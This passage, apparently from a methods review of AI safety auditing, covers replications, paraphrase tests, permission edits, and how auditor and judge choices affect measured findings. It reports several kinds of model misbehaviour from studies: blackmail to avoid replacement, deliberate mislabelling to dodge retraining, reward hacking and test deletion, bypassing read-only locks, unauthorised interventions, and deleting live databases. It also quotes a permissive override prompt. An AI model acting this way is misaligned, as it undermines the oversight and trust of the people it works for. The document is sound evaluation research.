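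The 20-run counts of Lynch and colleagues address much of the complaint about anecdotes, but repeating a run doesn't supply a control. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used matched controls in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt publicly reported incidents in which AI agents caused harm or carried out an attacker's aims, and paired each rebuild with a copy that lacked only the cause named in the report.

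A Replit coding agent once deleted a customer's live database. A reconstruction of the incident gives current models a project whose tests use the live site's database, while in the control the tests use a temporary one. The models wiped the live records in about half of the reconstructed sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. The deletions therefore depend on the shared database, not just on the task.

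Wang and colleagues attempted 108 such replications, with five models and three runs per model in each condition. A statistical test supported the reported cause in 32 of them. Another 23 produced some harm but too little to pass the test, 51 produced none, and 2 had no control. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues report that the system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of cases. That figure counts any harm and includes 39 cases that produced harm only after the team had tried older or weaker models or adjusted the rebuild.

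The 51 replications without harm in the main runs don't show that the original reports were false, since seeing no harm in 15 sessions is compatible with a rate of up to 20%. When the team reran 15 of the replications 30 times each with one model, the same ones caused harm as before. The replicated incidents came from public reports, not from an auditing agent, so the percentages don't carry over to audits.

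### From recurrence to disposition

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that researchers can't observe such dispositions directly and have to infer them from patterns across prompts, contexts and disturbances. A high recurrence rate in one scenario doesn't establish such a pattern.

In the 2025 blackmail study, for example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of samples in one version of the scenario, so the behaviour was highly repeatable. But the researchers had written the scenario to suggest that only blackmail would protect the model's goals. In the control condition, where the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, they found no misaligned behaviour.

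Comparing scenarios can suggest a model's underlying tendency. In the Summer 2026 study, Grok 4.3 intervened without authorisation in only 3 of 20 pipeline runs, but tampered with records in 19 of 20 fraud runs. A tendency to do what the user wants would explain both. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the reverse pattern, with 19 interventions and only 6 cases of tampering. Kimi K2.6 doesn't fit a simple scale from obedient to defiant, because it had high counts of both interventions (11) and tampering (17). Two scenarios are too few to establish what a model's underlying tendency is.

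A model may also behave as it does because it suspects a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that the pipeline scenario might be an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues consider these numbers too small to show much either way. The 8 runs also aren't a clean control group, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

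The reasons a model gives in a transcript are weak evidence too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the blackmail scenario with four openly available reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. For each model, they took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail, cut each trace at every sentence, and generated 100 new continuations from each cut to see how that sentence affected the outcome.

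Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect on whether the model went on to commit blackmail, and they disappeared easily when the researchers resampled them. Sentences that set out a plan had more influence. Someone who read only one trace might have concluded that the model acted to survive. The experiment shows that the stated motive isn't enough to establish why the model acted. It doesn't rule out self-preservation, though, since a tendency could shape the whole trace without depending on any one sentence.

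Confusion is another possible cause. *Model Incrimination* argues that concerning behaviour alone doesn't establish misalignment, and sets up six test environments for practising how to tell confusion from misalignment. The difference affects what a developer should do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that asks for approval before destructive actions should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would get around the filter.

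Lynch and colleagues found firmer evidence of a motive in a simpler task, where they could change one sentence at a time. They gave models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refuses an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, they told the models that transcripts with this label would be used as negative examples in training, which would discourage such refusals in future models. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. The rate fell to 27.8% when they mentioned no consequence, and to 16.7% when they attached the consequence to the opposite label.

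The transcripts and the correct answer were the same throughout, so confusion about the task can't explain the difference. With a stricter definition of the labels, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in only 6.7% of calls under the original consequence, but it returned no valid label in 75.6%. Most such responses from the Claude models were deliberate refusals. A tester who counted only wrong labels would have concluded that the new wording had largely removed the tendency, even though the model was still declining to give the correct label in most calls.

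## Rewording the prompts the target sees

A behaviour can recur reliably under one wording and disappear under another. In the clinic example, the auditor wrote "tidy up", but a real manager could have phrased the same request many other ways. If the target deletes records only when the prompt contains that phrase, the finding has little bearing on real clinics. A paraphrase test measures how much a result depends on the prompt's exact wording.

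### How a paraphrase test works

The tester first holds everything constant except the wording. In the clinic example, they can freeze the conversation just after the search results come in, as for resampling, and change only the manager's earlier message. They then write several rewordings by hand or have a model generate them, and check that each one keeps the task, facts and permissions of the original. They run every wording the same number of times and compare how much the results vary between wordings with how much they vary within one wording.

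People often skip the equivalence check. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) did one carefully in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. They study a choice between helping a person or animal who is at little risk and saving an object that is about to be damaged. In one prompt, rain falls on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model must decide which to move under an awning first.

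Li and colleagues had a model rewrite each of their 285 prompts once. They told it to keep the subject, object, setting and numbers, to keep both options in their original order, and not to add hazards, moral rules or a third option. Two other models then separately judged whether each rewrite meant the same, kept the constraints of the task, read as natural English and really changed the wording. A rewrite had to pass all four criteria with both judges, and 262 did. Li and colleagues also read 50 rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning, although that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7%.

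An audit needs the same check, with explicit attention to permissions, and the tester should finish it before anyone sees how the target responds.

For example, suppose the clinic assistant deletes a record in 11, 9, 12, 10 and 2 of 20 resamples under five wordings. If all five wordings had the same underlying rate, the counts would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, but the observed standard deviation is 4.0. Under a chi-squared test, which compares the counts with their common average, chance alone would produce so large a spread about 1% of the time, so the fifth wording probably does matter. With only four resamples per wording, the same pattern might appear as 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0, and chance alone would produce at least that much spread nearly three times in four.

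Li and colleagues ran each accepted rewrite four times and compared the results with those for the originals. In the four models they tested, the share of responses that put the person or animal first did not shift reliably. For GLM 5.3 Flash it rose by 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.8 to +9.1, so a moderate shift is still possible. They judged the originals and the rewrites by different procedures, which could have hidden a small effect. Each prompt had only one rewrite, so the test can show whether rewording changes the average but not how much the responses to a given prompt vary with its wording. Li and colleagues warn that other rewordings might have an effect.

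### Where a change stops being a paraphrase

Rewordings range from trivial changes of format to changes that alter the request itself.

| Kind of change | The clinic manager's message | Still a paraphrase? |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Please tidy up the duplicate entries before we close." | |
| Formatting | The same words in lower case without a full stop | Yes |
| Typos | "Please tidy up teh duplicate entires before we close." | Yes, if names and numbers stay readable |
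| Vocabulary and word order | "Before closing time, please clear out the double entries." | Yes |
| Tone | "I'm begging you, get these duplicates sorted before we close!" | Doubtful, because the target may infer an emergency |
| Hypothetical framing | "Suppose a manager asked you to tidy up duplicate entries. What would you do?" | No, because it asks for a description instead of an action |
| New fact | "Please tidy up the duplicate entries. We have a full backup." | No |
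| New permission | "Please tidy up the duplicate entries. Delete whatever you think best." | No |

The changes at the top of the table tend to have small average effects, at least on tests of ability. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of text changes intended to preserve meaning, reports that realistic typos lowered accuracy on 1,172 multiple-choice questions by 2.3 percentage points and extra whitespace lowered it by 0.3 points.

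Simple word changes can matter more in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for another planet. Its hand-written rewordings replace "imagine" with words like "picture", or "creature" with "organism". One model's average score was 5.16 with the baseline prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the five rewordings. Each average comes from only 10 outputs, so some of the difference may be due to sampling.

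Hypothetical framing is harder to classify because it may leave a request for information nearly intact but turns a request for action into a question. It can also remove the harmful part of a request. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests as indirect or hypothetical questions. A judge model rated only 82.4% of these rewrites as keeping the original intent, compared with 91.9% of ordinary paraphrases. A harmless answer to a softened question doesn't show that the model has become safer, because the request itself has changed.

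### Small average effects, large changes on single requests

Research on prompt wording began with tests of models' abilities. Zhou and colleagues recount that Sclar and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2023, found that accuracy varies widely between equivalent prompt formats. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues called for evaluations that use many prompts instead of one.

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to refusals. They took 370 harmful requests and made four more versions of each: a paraphrase produced by translating the text into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and the indirect question. Five models answered every version at temperature 0, and a judge model labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

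No version consistently produced the most unsafe answers. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a reworded version and the original showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made unsafe answers less common. But 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one reworded version. Rewording made some answers safer and others less safe, and these effects largely cancelled out in the averages.

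Extra attempts will turn up extra failures by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ran the original wording five times on two of the models. None of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain why 9.2% and 6.2% of requests to those two models became unsafe after rewording. They did not run this control for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest figure. Setting the temperature to 0 does not always remove sampling noise, and it didn't for Larsen's smaller models.

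An auditor who already has a finding needs to know how often the opposite change occurs, from unsafe to safe, and the published rates give a lower limit. DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers to 70 of the original requests but to only 51 of the paraphrases, so at least 19 of the 70 unsafe results, or 27%, did not recur. Some of these may not have recurred because the paraphrase changed the intent of the request, which the judge found in about 30 of the 370 paraphrases. Still, a tester who reported those 70 requests as findings would have had reason to try a second wording.

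The study tested single requests on a fixed benchmark, and the models are now old. It made most of its rewordings by machine translation through Chinese, so it covers only a narrow range of the ways people might reword a request.

### Honesty, persuasion and sycophancy under 26 variations

In July 2026, a small team on a training programme spent five days testing whether wording affects three behaviours that auditors look for besides refusal. They used MASK to test honesty, APE to measure whether a model attempts to persuade the user, and their own test for sycophancy. Judge models gave a yes-or-no verdict on MASK and APE and a score between 0 and 1 on sycophancy.

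GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the user prompts, which the team sorted into tiers ranging from formatting and typos to tone, sentiment and framing. Some variations applied the same change at different strengths. The team tested 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8. It used only two base prompts each for MASK and APE and three for sycophancy, which left enough budget to run each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

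The team found no clear trend with model size or depth of rewording, though they had expected larger models to be steadier and deeper rewordings to have larger effects. Effects differed between models, and a pattern that held for one model on one test usually did not appear on another.

The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently raised sycophancy. The effect was smaller in more capable models, but the weaker Llama models account for much of that relationship. The team acknowledges that it picked this result out of many. The 26 variations and three tests give 78 combinations, and about four would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Hypothetical framing is also a poor example of a paraphrase, so the result may reflect a change in the task.

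The team also compared the average absolute change from rewording a prompt with the change from repeating the same prompt. On the sycophancy test, nearly all models changed more under rewording. Most also did on MASK and APE, but the pattern was less clear.

In this comparison, absolute differences based on four repeats look large even when wording has no effect. Take a yes-or-no behaviour with a true rate of 50%. The standard error is 25 percentage points for a rate measured in 4 runs and 11 points for one measured in 20, so the difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(25² + 11²), or about 27 points. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling across the 26 variations, so the average absolute difference is about 22 points for a single base prompt. Averaging two base prompts before taking absolute values lowers it to about 15 points, but adding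 more variations doesn't lower it.

The control comparison is subject to chance differences too, and their size depends on how the team divided the 20 baseline runs.

| Division of the baseline runs | Average chance difference | Effect on the comparison with rewording (22 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 18 points | Rewording looks influential when it isn't |
| 4 against the other 16 | 23 points | Roughly fair |
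| 1 against the other 19 | 50 points | Real effects of wording may stay hidden |

The sycophancy scores aren't yes-or-no, so the exact figures would differ, but the order would be the same. The team describes its control only as the change when the same prompt is repeated, and doesn't state how it divided the runs. If the groups were the same size and wording had no effect, each model would have had a roughly even chance of falling above or below the control, so nearly all 14 falling on the same side would be strong evidence that wording matters for sycophancy. If the team compared two halves of the runs, some of the pattern is an artefact. The team has published its code and data, so redoing the comparison with groups of four would settle the question.

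Many models scored close to 0 or 1, which creates another problem. If a model lies in 2% of runs whatever the wording, there is a 67% chance that all 20 baseline runs of a prompt are honest, which makes the control difference exactly zero. In that case, a single lie in the 104 runs of the 26 variations is enough to make rewording look more influential than repetition, and the chance of at least one is 88%. This floor effect could account for some of the weaker pattern on MASK and APE.

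The study's main limitation is its small number of base prompts, since two or three can't represent honesty or sycophancy in general. The team also names two sources of error it had not yet examined, the quality of the generated variations and the reliability of the judges. The study gives some reason to think that wording affects sycophancy scores, but no usable estimate of how much.

### Changing permissions instead of wording

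Some studies report far larger effects from small edits to a prompt, but the edits change more than the wording. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* ran the 2025 blackmail scenario on seven smaller models, 100 times per condition. Ministral 8B blackmailed the fictional executive in 18% of runs with the standard system prompt and in 68% with a few added lines of permissive text. The rate for Gemma 3 12B rose from 28% to 61%.

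Chance can't explain the rise for Ministral, as the Wilson intervals with 100 runs per condition are 12% to 27% and 58% to 76%, which don't overlap. But the added text gives the model permissions that the original prompt did not contain. It allows the model to use personal information about stakeholders, and it ends with "All strategies are acceptable when pursuing your primary directive. Do not hold back."

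The extra length of the prompt is not a likely cause. An instruction not to jeopardise human safety also makes the prompt longer, but adding it reduced blackmail to 8% for Ministral and 15% for Gemma.

A sequel in May 2026 covered 22 models from nine developers and added scenarios about leaking secrets and letting someone die. It used up to five versions of the system prompt, including one that announced a review by a compliance team and one that ruled out any human review. Those two versions change a fact about the situation, while the safety and permissive versions change what the model is allowed to do. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91% of runs with the standard prompt, 71% with the announced review and 9% with the safety instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs under every version, but Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test, so its low rate may not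 carry over to real use.

None of these edits would pass an equivalence check. The results show that behaviour depends on instructions, as it should to some extent, and they should be reported separately from the results of paraphrasing. If a finding disappears when the tester removes a permission, the developer can fix the system prompt. That fix isn't available when a finding disappears because the tester replaced "tidy up" with "clear out", since users will phrase their requests however they like. Permissive prompts are still worth testing because people who build agents do write things like "use all available tools" without meaning to allow blackmail, and they may see the choice between two such sentences as only a choice of wording.

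Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, show the same effect of permissions with an auditing agent. Their auditor takes over partway through a real coding session and continues the conversation with a new target. In one scenario, the target has to edit a file, but the attempt fails because the file is read-only. Each of the three targets tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of its 100 sessions.

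The error message is ambiguous, since a target could mistake the lock for a fault that needs repair. Lim and Neo therefore restarted from the same 100 points with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer triggered the judge, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. The original finding was highly repeatable in all three models, but for two of them it depended on there being no explicit rule.

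A tester can separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from that of its wording by comparing an edit that changes the meaning with one that changes only the wording. Li and colleagues did this with the written reasoning of three Qwen models, which often contained a general rule that people or animals come before property. When they neutralised the rule, the models put the person or animal first about 10 to 15 percentage points less often. Paraphrasing the rule had no such effect. In an audit, the tester could replace a suspicious sentence in the system message with a paraphrase in one set of runs and with a neutral sentence in another.

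### Rewording a longer conversation

No published study appears to have tested a multi-turn audit with paraphrases that were checked for equivalence. Lynch and colleagues show some of their case studies under slightly different scenario descriptions, but they don't check whether the descriptions are equivalent. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a fixed benchmark, adds 180 paraphrases and 90 counter-arguments to its original 90 items. It adds them separately, so it measures the effects of rewording and of a longer exchange, but not the effect of rewording within a longer exchange.

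One difficulty is that the rest of the conversation changes along with the reworded message, as in any re-audit. Rewording the auditor's brief instead doesn't avoid this, because the auditor then writes a new conversation.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of human conversations with AI assistants, holds the earlier conversation fixed, rewrites one human message and compares the assistant's next replies. The rewrites deliberately change what the person is doing, so they aren't paraphrases, but the design would work equally well with rewordings that pass an equivalence check.

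The study analyses its pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcomes differ between the two versions. Suppose a tester freezes 100 audit conversations before the decisive step and rewords one message in each. In 14 of them, the target misbehaves only under the original wording, and in 4, only under the new wording. If wording had no effect, the misbehaviour in each of these 18 pairs would be equally likely to occur under either wording, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

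A split of 9 to 9 would be harder to interpret. The outcome would have changed in 18 conversations with no shift in the average, either because the target samples its words at random or because the rewording encourages the behaviour in some conversations and discourages it in others, as in the refusal study. The tester would need to run each version of each conversation several times to tell these two explanations apart.

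The frozen design also covers only the target's next output. A reworded request might not change the first reply but still lead to a different result ten messages later. To detect this, the tester can let the auditor continue several times from each version, though this adds the auditor's own variation to the measurement. The 100 coding sessions of Lim and Neo would be convenient for this, since they come from real users and already have marked points from which an auditor can continue.

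## When the auditor or the judge is changed

Changing the auditor or the judge can make a finding disappear even when the target and the seed instruction stay the same. In the clinic example, a newer auditor might create scenarios in which all the duplicates are exact copies, so deleting one does no harm. A different judge might lower the original transcript's score from 8 to 5 because it treats "tidy up" as permission to delete. In both cases the behaviour would seem to have gone away, although the target would still delete the record in the original scenario.

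### The same brief, a different auditor

Some models are poor auditors. When Anthropic tried five models as auditors for Petri's launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as if it were the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Anthropic's researchers weren't confident that any of the five was better than the rest. OpenAI's o4-mini had elicited much more misaligned behaviour than the others in earlier experiments, but those used a different system prompt for the auditor.

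Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on auditors in *Audit tools of the trade*. They used Petri to test coding agents for harmful compliance, reward hacking and sycophancy. Harmful compliance means following harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary work. Reward hacking means making a project's checks pass without doing the work they check for. Sycophancy here means endorsing a defective code change because the user pushes for it.

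Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each auditor-target pair ran 20 audits of up to 60 turns for every behaviour and condition. A panel of three judge models (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3) scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and Slater and colleagues averaged the three scores.

The choice of auditor mattered even when the auditors had only the standard instructions. For reward hacking, DeepSeek averaged 1.7 with GPT-5.6 as the auditor and 3.9 with Grok, while the Grok target averaged 1.7 and 4.8 respectively. The audits don't show that Grok, which Slater and colleagues chose as a model with fewer guardrails, is the stronger auditor in general. In the sycophancy audits of the Grok target, GPT-5.6 got the higher average, 3.35 against 2.35, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

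Auditors can also fail to carry out an audit. Most of the planned harmful-compliance audits with GPT-5.6 failed because its provider's safeguards flagged the requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, so Slater and colleagues excluded this auditor from their analysis of that behaviour. In one sycophancy run, Grok wrote its tool calls as plain text, so no audit took place. The transcript still got the lowest possible score, and anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the audit had found no sycophancy.

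### What the auditor has read

Slater and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether extra material makes an auditor more effective. In the first condition, the auditor got no extra material. In the second, it could browse a real codebase for inspiration, that of pgspot, an open-source tool that checks database scripts for security problems. In the third, it could read the abstract of a paper introducing a benchmark for a similar behaviour, along with transcripts of the target's earlier performance on that benchmark, sorted by whether the target had misbehaved. The description of the behaviour and the setting was word for word the same in all three conditions, and the target saw only what the auditor produced from the material.

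For reward hacking, the average scores were as follows.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

In the top row, the 95% intervals are 1.1 to 1.7 with the codebase and 8.7 to 9.4 with the transcripts. The same auditor, given the same target and description, found almost no reward hacking with the codebase and severe reward hacking with the transcripts.

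Slater and colleagues tested these differences by fitting an ordinal logistic model to the scores for each behaviour. This model uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. It estimates how each kind of material changes the odds of scoring above any given level. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change.

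For reward hacking, the odds ratio across all four pairs was 0.28 for the codebase (95% interval 0.15 to 0.52) and 24.7 for the transcripts (12.4 to 49.2). If half the runs scored above 3 without extra material, the codebase would lower that share to 22% and the transcripts would raise it to 96%. If only 10% did, the transcripts would raise the share to 73%, so an odds ratio of 24.7 doesn't make an outcome 24.7 times as likely.

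The transcripts raised scores in every pair, but the codebase clearly lowered them only when Grok was the auditor. With GPT-5.6, the scores were already close to 1 and could hardly fall further, so those two pairs can't show whether the codebase suppresses the behaviour.

For harmful compliance and sycophancy, the extra material had no significant overall effect (p = 0.055 and p = 0.095), but opposite effects can cancel out. When GPT-5.6 ran the sycophancy audits, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.35 to 5.0. DeepSeek therefore looked clearly more sycophantic than Grok without the codebase, but slightly less so with it. The effect differed significantly between pairs for all three behaviours. Slater and colleagues treat the results for single pairs as descriptive only, which is prudent because they made 20 such comparisons without correcting for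 the number of tests.

When Slater and colleagues reran the reward-hacking audits with only the benchmark's abstract, they reproduced most of the increase seen with the transcripts. The transcripts still seemed to add a little, especially when Grok was the target, but their large effect is unlikely to come from auditors studying a target's past behaviour and exploiting its weaknesses.

The abstract probably helped because it shows the auditor what kind of task to build, whichever model it is auditing. The standard brief only describes an agent that makes checks pass without doing the work. The abstract describes programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so that nobody can pass them honestly, and mentions agents that delete failing tests.

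A second follow-up supports this reading. Slater and colleagues took five reward-hacking seed instructions from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) and ran each one four times per pair and condition. With these instructions, the transcripts and abstract no longer raised the scores, even though both sets of audits are presented as measuring reward hacking. Each of the borrowed instructions already requires the auditor to include a test that no change to the code can satisfy, so the abstract added little.

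### Why a codebase might lower the scores

The effect of the codebase did carry over to the borrowed seed instructions. When Slater and colleagues replaced pgspot with Kissane and colleagues' library of codebases, reward hacking still fell in three of the four pairs.

The codebase may constrain the auditor. To elicit reward hacking, an auditor needs a task that the target can't complete honestly, which is probably easier to set up in an invented project than in a working one. The blocked audits show that a codebase can change how an auditor works. GPT-5.6 triggered the safeguards when it had no extra material or only transcripts, but not when it had the codebase, perhaps because it no longer had to reason its way to a harmful task.

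Alternatively, the target may behave better because the scene is more realistic. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may treat workarounds as acceptable in a toy problem but take a real project more seriously. The usual concern about artificial tests is the opposite. Anthropic warns that a model may act more cautiously in a test than in real use and, if so, greater realism should bring out more misbehaviour.

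The judges' realism ratings give this explanation some support. The codebase raised them by more than a point only in the reward-hacking audits that Grok ran, and those are also the audits in which reward hacking clearly fell. But realism can't explain all the differences in the table. When GPT-5.6 had the transcripts and audited the Grok target, the judges rated its scenarios 7.9 for realism, higher than the 7.5 they gave Grok's scenarios with the codebase. Yet the target's reward-hacking score was 6.1 with GPT-5.6 as auditor and 1.3 with Grok.

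Other experiments on realism have had mixed results. Kissane and colleagues measured realism by showing a judge model an audit transcript next to one from real use and asking which was real. Their library of system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the audit from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking in the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not change significantly. When the target was the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, the rate rose slightly, with wide error bars.

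Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make every message from the auditor more lifelike. At each turn, the auditor drafted four candidate messages. A second copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it, and after two rounds the copy chose the version that looked most like real use. The researchers compared this method with ordinary Petri audits on 149 seed instructions.

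Realism improved for all four targets. The judges' score for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The scenarios had changed in the same way for every target, becoming less blatant and more gradual, so Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference to how the targets responded. Sonnet 4.6 often refused an openly harmful request but went along with the same harm when it came up during routine work. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to stand down and could not reach a responsible person. The more realistic scenarios never combined these conditions, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through internal channels instead.

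The extra realism also made audits drift from their briefs, most of all for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 criticised the drafts, it considered the purpose of the seed instruction in about 9% of its comments, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The audits returned to topic when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism instead, although this check used only ten audits. GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour was still lower among audits that had stayed on topic, so drift alone doesn't explain the difference.

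A tester who makes an audit more realistic therefore usually changes the situation too. To choose between the two explanations for the codebase effect, one could count the runs in which the target faced a check it couldn't honestly pass. If the codebase made such runs rarer, the auditor explains the lower scores. If they were just as common but the target cheated in fewer of them, realism is the more likely cause.

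The number of turns available to the auditor also matters. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, spread over several branches of the conversation. The most concerning branch scored higher than either the ordinary audit or the more realistic one. Some of that increase comes from choosing the worst of several branches.

### Twelve ways to instruct one judge

Rewording a judge's instructions can change a result, just as rewording the target's prompts can. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured this on HarmBench, a fixed benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Six models answered each request once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer as harmful or not harmful under 12 different judge prompts. The answers and the judge model stayed the same, so the judge prompts were the main thing that could change the results.

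All 12 prompts contained the same definition of harm. They differed in whether the judge had to assess an answer claim by claim or give a single overall verdict, and in whether the judge was given an expert persona. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways.

The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on its prompt, a range of 24.2 percentage points. Most of this came from wording alone, since rewording the same combination changed the share by up to 20.1 points. Some of the strictest prompts introduced the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator", a change that few readers would expect to go with so many more harmful verdicts.

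DeepSeek V3 was rated the least safe model under every prompt, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt. One prompt gave them harmful rates of 7.9% and 5.8%, respectively, while another gave 15.0% and 16.8%.

The 24-point range overstates the problem for most kinds of harm. Requests involving copyright made up a quarter of the benchmark, and the share of their answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, and harassment didn't vary at all because the judge found no harmful answers there. People can disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, and the wording of the prompt seems to matter most in such cases. Many audit findings also depend on disputable judgments, such as whether the clinic manager's request authorised the deletion.

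Zhang's experiment can't show which of the 12 prompts is right, because it had no human verdicts for comparison. It also doesn't measure how much the choice of judge model matters. In a second analysis with three judge models, GLM-5 gave the most "harmful" verdicts, but it received all the prompt versions that had already proved strict with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its higher rate may come from the prompts rather than the model.

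### How far a panel of judges agrees

A tester can reduce the influence of any one judge by averaging scores from several, but using a panel can still change which transcripts count as findings. Suppose three judges give the clinic transcript 8, 8 and 4. The average is 6.7, below the tester's threshold of 7, so the transcript doesn't count as a finding even though two of the three judges would have flagged it.

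Slater and colleagues measured the agreement within their panel with Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how much the judges disagree about the same transcript with how much they would disagree if their scores were paired up at random:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agree no better than chance. Alpha was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy. Slater and colleagues call this agreement moderate.

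Judges can disagree because one is stricter than another or because they rank the transcripts differently. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, points out that if judges merely use the scale differently, alpha will be low but their rank correlation will be high. In Slater and colleagues' panel, the rank correlation between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 was around 0.9 for all three behaviours, but MiniMax M2.5's correlations with the other two were only 0.60 to 0.73. MiniMax therefore ordered the transcripts differently, and replacing it could have changed which ones stood out.

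Alpha was much lower for the realism ratings, at 0.15 or less. Slater and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the ratings. If nearly every scenario gets an 8 or a 9, even randomly paired scores rarely differ by more than a point, so ordinary one-point differences can push alpha towards zero. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the ratings are a weak basis for deciding whether realism caused the drop in reward hacking.

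Anthropic found systematic differences between judges when it launched Petri. o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and rated concerning transcripts too low compared with the other judges. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its scores for other targets were closer to theirs. A tester who switched the judge from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5 might therefore think OpenAI's models had improved.

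### From ten points to yes or no

Changing the rubric can change the findings even when the judges stay the same. Slater and colleagues had their panel score the audits that used the borrowed seed instructions twice, once on Petri's 10-point scale and once with the yes-or-no rubric of Kissane and colleagues. On the 10-point scale, the codebase clearly lowered reward hacking in three of the four pairs and the transcripts had no effect. With the yes-or-no rubric, the codebase seemed to lower it and the transcripts seemed to raise it, but neither effect was significant.

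Slater and colleagues think the coarser scale is the likely reason. A yes-or-no verdict discards information. If the codebase lowers a transcript's score from 5 to 2, a yes-or-no judge may well return "no" both times.

But the two rubrics also differ in what they count. Kissane and colleagues count only tampering that the target began on its own after the user had clearly forbidden changes to the tests. If the simulated user later insists that the tests must pass, the judge must answer "no", because the target could reasonably take this as permission. Their seed instructions have the auditor try other phrasings when the target behaves well, so some runs probably contain such pressure. A transcript like that could correctly get an 8 for reward hacking under one rubric and a "no" under the other.

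The tester can separate the two causes with little extra work by turning the existing 10-point scores into yes-or-no verdicts, counting every score of 7 or more as a "yes". This keeps the original definition of reward hacking, so any loss of significance must come from the coarser scale.

### Why a consistent judge can still be wrong

In preliminary experiments with Petri, Anthropic tested the judge's consistency by having it score each transcript twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic's researchers argue that some variation helps in exploration, because a judge that never varies could underrate a whole group of important transcripts every time. This variation is less useful to a tester who wants to know whether a particular finding recurs.

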